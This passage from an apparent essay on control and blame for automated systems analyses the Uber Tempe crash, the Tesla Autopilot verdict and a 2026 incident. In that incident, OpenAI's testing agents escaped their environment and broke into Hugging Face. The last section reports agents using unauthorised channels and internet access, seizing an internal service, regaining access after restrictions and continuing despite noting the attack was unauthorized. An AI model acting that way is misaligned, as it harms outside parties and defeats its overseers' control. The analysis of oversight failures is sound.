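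The experiment would need about 370 people across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on the hospital's IT staff. Testing whether goal fit matters more when the button is disconnected would take about 1,500 people if that difference were half as large. Researchers should then repeat the test with professional drone operators over several shifts, because someone who meets one dangerous fault in a thousand flights may react quite differently from a volunteer who meets ten in ten flights.

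## Accident investigations and court cases

Experimenters decide what each participant can see and do, but investigators of a real accident have to work this out from recordings, interviews and company files, and the people they interview may face prosecution. Three cases left unusually detailed records: a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Tesla that killed a woman in 2019, and a group of AI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026. In each case, it matters who could have changed the outcome, whether the system was doing what those people wanted, and who was held responsible for the harm.

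### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had equipped the car with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

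| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
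| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In an emergency, the software waited one second before braking hard, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

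Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The brakes and steering worked, the street lighting was good enough, and Vasquez had full authority to take over. But she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect her, or anyone else, to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded in time to the alert, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact, but an operator who was watching the road, as her job required, would not have needed it.

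Uber's managers and engineers had other opportunities to intervene, and months in which to do so. The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so it could probably have made these changes earlier.

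In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Yet its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

The car avoided hard braking on doubtful evidence, as its designers intended. But they also wanted it not to hit people, so it failed the tracking condition even though Vasquez could have stopped it, like the courier drone that flies the wrong way despite having a working stop button.

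Any one of several changes would probably have saved Herzberg, such as the operator, Vasquez, looking up or the braking system staying on. The fact that Vasquez could have prevented the crash is therefore no evidence that Uber could not have.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB names a "probable cause" without assigning blame, and in this case it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

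The criminal case was more one-sided. Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed it because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

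The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a system who takes the blame for it despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the people who made it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

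Vasquez fits only part of this description. Prosecutors charged only her, although Uber's managers also seem indirectly to blame because they created the conditions for the crash. But she did have control, since she had a working brake and enough time to use it, and she had been watching a screen instead of the road.

Vasquez has some excuse, because the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system badly when it rarely fails. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people monitor automated systems very poorly, and that they get worse as the system gets better. A company that gives someone a job most people do badly should expect failures, which is a good argument for blaming Uber too. It is a weaker argument for excusing Vasquez, because she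 could have put her phone away. An operator who kept her eyes on the road, let her mind wander and braked half a second too late would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

The term therefore describes how the courts distributed punishment better than it describes what Vasquez deserved. It also fits the responses of the survey participants who assigned the most blame to the driver of a partially automated car.

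### The Tesla verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that the car was travelling at 62 mph. It ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Chevrolet. She died and he was badly hurt.

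McGee could have braked until the last few seconds. Nobody at Tesla could have intervened during the drive, but the company's engineers had years beforehand to decide where Autopilot would work and how it would check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, saying that he had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. If he had, the car was going at the speed he chose, but it did nothing to serve his more distant goal of arriving without killing anyone.

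In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The jury thought the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

CBT News lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The total is $242.6 million, which headlines give as $242 million or $243 million. If the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. The punitive damages aren't divided by share of fault, because they punish Tesla's own conduct. McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, so the 67% of the fault that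 the jury assigned to him did not determine what he paid.

These percentages are the closest a court has come to the shares that Mu and Najib calculate, but jurors don't use a formula or explain their reasoning. The jurors may have meant only that McGee was about twice as much at fault as Tesla, since 67% and 33% are two thirds and one third, rounded. The percentages don't measure how much either party could have reduced the chance of a crash. McGee would almost certainly have stopped if he had been looking at the road, but it is harder to know whether a stricter version of Autopilot would have kept him looking. Fault also depends on how careless each party was, and a party can be very careless but have little influence on what happens.

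In both the Tesla and Uber cases, a distracted driver had a working brake and the company relied on the driver's attention. Tesla lost in court and Uber did not, but this is poor evidence that Tesla was more responsible. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the victims in a civil case usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided what percentage of the fault was Uber's.

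The verdict against Tesla may be overturned or reduced on appeal. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set it aside in February 2026 and held that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, and its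 latest entry is from July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. No operator approved their individual actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

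People at OpenAI had several chances to notice and stop what was happening. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and found cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- **27 June.** A security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test run, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
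- **5 July.** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and added restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **19 July.** Another alert led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the runs. The next day it linked them to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

Hugging Face had already begun to respond when OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked for certain login details to be cancelled and discovered that they already had been.

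OpenAI's staff had weeks to act, compared with Vasquez's few seconds. They also had the authority, since they took a service offline on 5 July and stopped runs on 19 July. But the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out cases where knowledge is divided like this.

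Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different failures. On 27 June, staff noticed the activity, considered stopping the run and decided not to, so it is fair to ask them to explain that decision. Stopping the run would probably not have prevented the break-in, however, unless OpenAI had also kept similar tests on hold until it understood the problem. After OpenAI did intervene, on 5 July, agents regained internet access within a day of the tests resuming.

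The sighting in May may have been a better opportunity. The model that carried out most of the break-in came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June. OpenAI found that some of this training had rewarded similar rule-breaking. Correcting it might have produced a model less inclined to break rules, but nobody can test that with much confidence now.

In one sense, the agents were pursuing their assigned task, because they were trying to pass the test. But OpenAI wanted to find out what they could do within its rules, and it calls their behaviour misaligned. Some agents described attacking an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning but continued anyway, and doing so did not improve their scores.

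OpenAI also made choices that increased the risk. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it concluded in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have detected that the incident was unsafe. OpenAI was in a similar position to Himmelreich's commander, who controls only the risk she takes by launching a patrolling weapon.

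OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to investigate independently. Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). It provides outside evidence about how the agents behaved during the break-in, but not about the sighting in May, the two earlier alerts or the eventual detection. Almost everything known about who could have stopped the agents, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company has published a long explanation and says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. This makes it answerable as an organisation, but doesn't settle whether any individual deserves blame.

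### Hindsight and missing evidence

Records like these can show that a brake worked, or that a warning reached a particular team two weeks before a break-in. They can refute a claim that nobody could have intervened, but they are less reliable for judging how obvious the danger was at the time.

Tempe's police called the Uber crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019), but they made that judgment already knowing where Herzberg would be. The NTSB was more careful. It considered where drivers normally look on a bend, and accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen her when the car's radar detected her. Investigators could assess OpenAI's decision of 27 June in a similar way. They could mix that alert with harmless ones, show them all to security staff who don't know the outcome,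 and count how many would have stopped the run.

Uber kept records of its camera checks only when they revealed a violation, so nobody can calculate what proportion of its operators used their phones. Accidents that operators prevent also get much less investigation than crashes do, so a collection of crashes can't show how often human supervision works.

Other evidence was never tested in court. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what she was looking at just before the crash. She told the NTSB she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a phone on her knee. Polk thought the video of the collision was probably inaccurate, and the NTSB found that the road was much brighter than it looked in the footage. The NTSB's conclusions also have limited use in court because federal law bars its accident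 reports from civil lawsuits for damages.

### Programmers and criminal liability

Polk's letter concerned Uber as a corporation, and prosecutors never charged any of its engineers. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) considers when the programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons could be criminally liable for deaths. Most crimes require both prohibited conduct, including its causal link to the harm, and a guilty state of mind. The chapter mostly concerns the causal link.

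The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the person's conduct. This test is too broad because it includes blameless people, such as the delivery van's dispatcher. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* therefore also requires that the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and that preventing it was part of the programmer's job. A programmer would not be in control if they could not have foreseen that a pedestrian would slip into the road, or that somebody else had mislabelled the training data. They might be in control if hackers attacked the system and they should have expected the attack and built in protection.

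Does control of this kind suffice for criminal liability? A short argument suggests that it doesn't:

1. A person is criminally liable for a death only if their conduct legally caused it and they had the state of mind that the crime requires.
2. A programmer can have control, and so have legally caused a death, without having that state of mind.
3. So control is not enough for criminal liability.

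Premise 2 is clearly true of manslaughter under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Manslaughter requires recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A programmer who could have foreseen a fault but never thought of it was not reckless. War crimes also require more than negligence, and lawyers disagree about whether even recklessness is enough under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

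The premise is less obvious for negligent homicide, which requires only that the person should have been aware of a substantial risk. A programmer who could have foreseen a risk, and whose job was to prevent it, is close to meeting that condition. But the Model Penal Code also requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so an ordinary programming mistake isn't a crime even if somebody dies.

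In the Uber case, a programmer who worked on predicting pedestrians' movements could have foreseen that some would cross away from a crosswalk, since Uber trained its operators to expect this. The programmer could answer that an operator was supposed to be watching. That is a fairly good defence for someone who knew nothing about how operators behaved, but a much weaker one for a manager who knew both that the software could not predict such pedestrians' movements and that Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones. The NTSB criticised Uber's organisation but did not identify anyone who knew both facts. If nobody did, the company could have had extensive control over the risk without any one employee being guilty of a crime.

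The Hugging Face case would probably be even harder to prosecute. Computer intrusion laws commonly require intent to gain unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to break in. An engineer with full power to stop the tests could have carelessly failed to do so without committing that crime.
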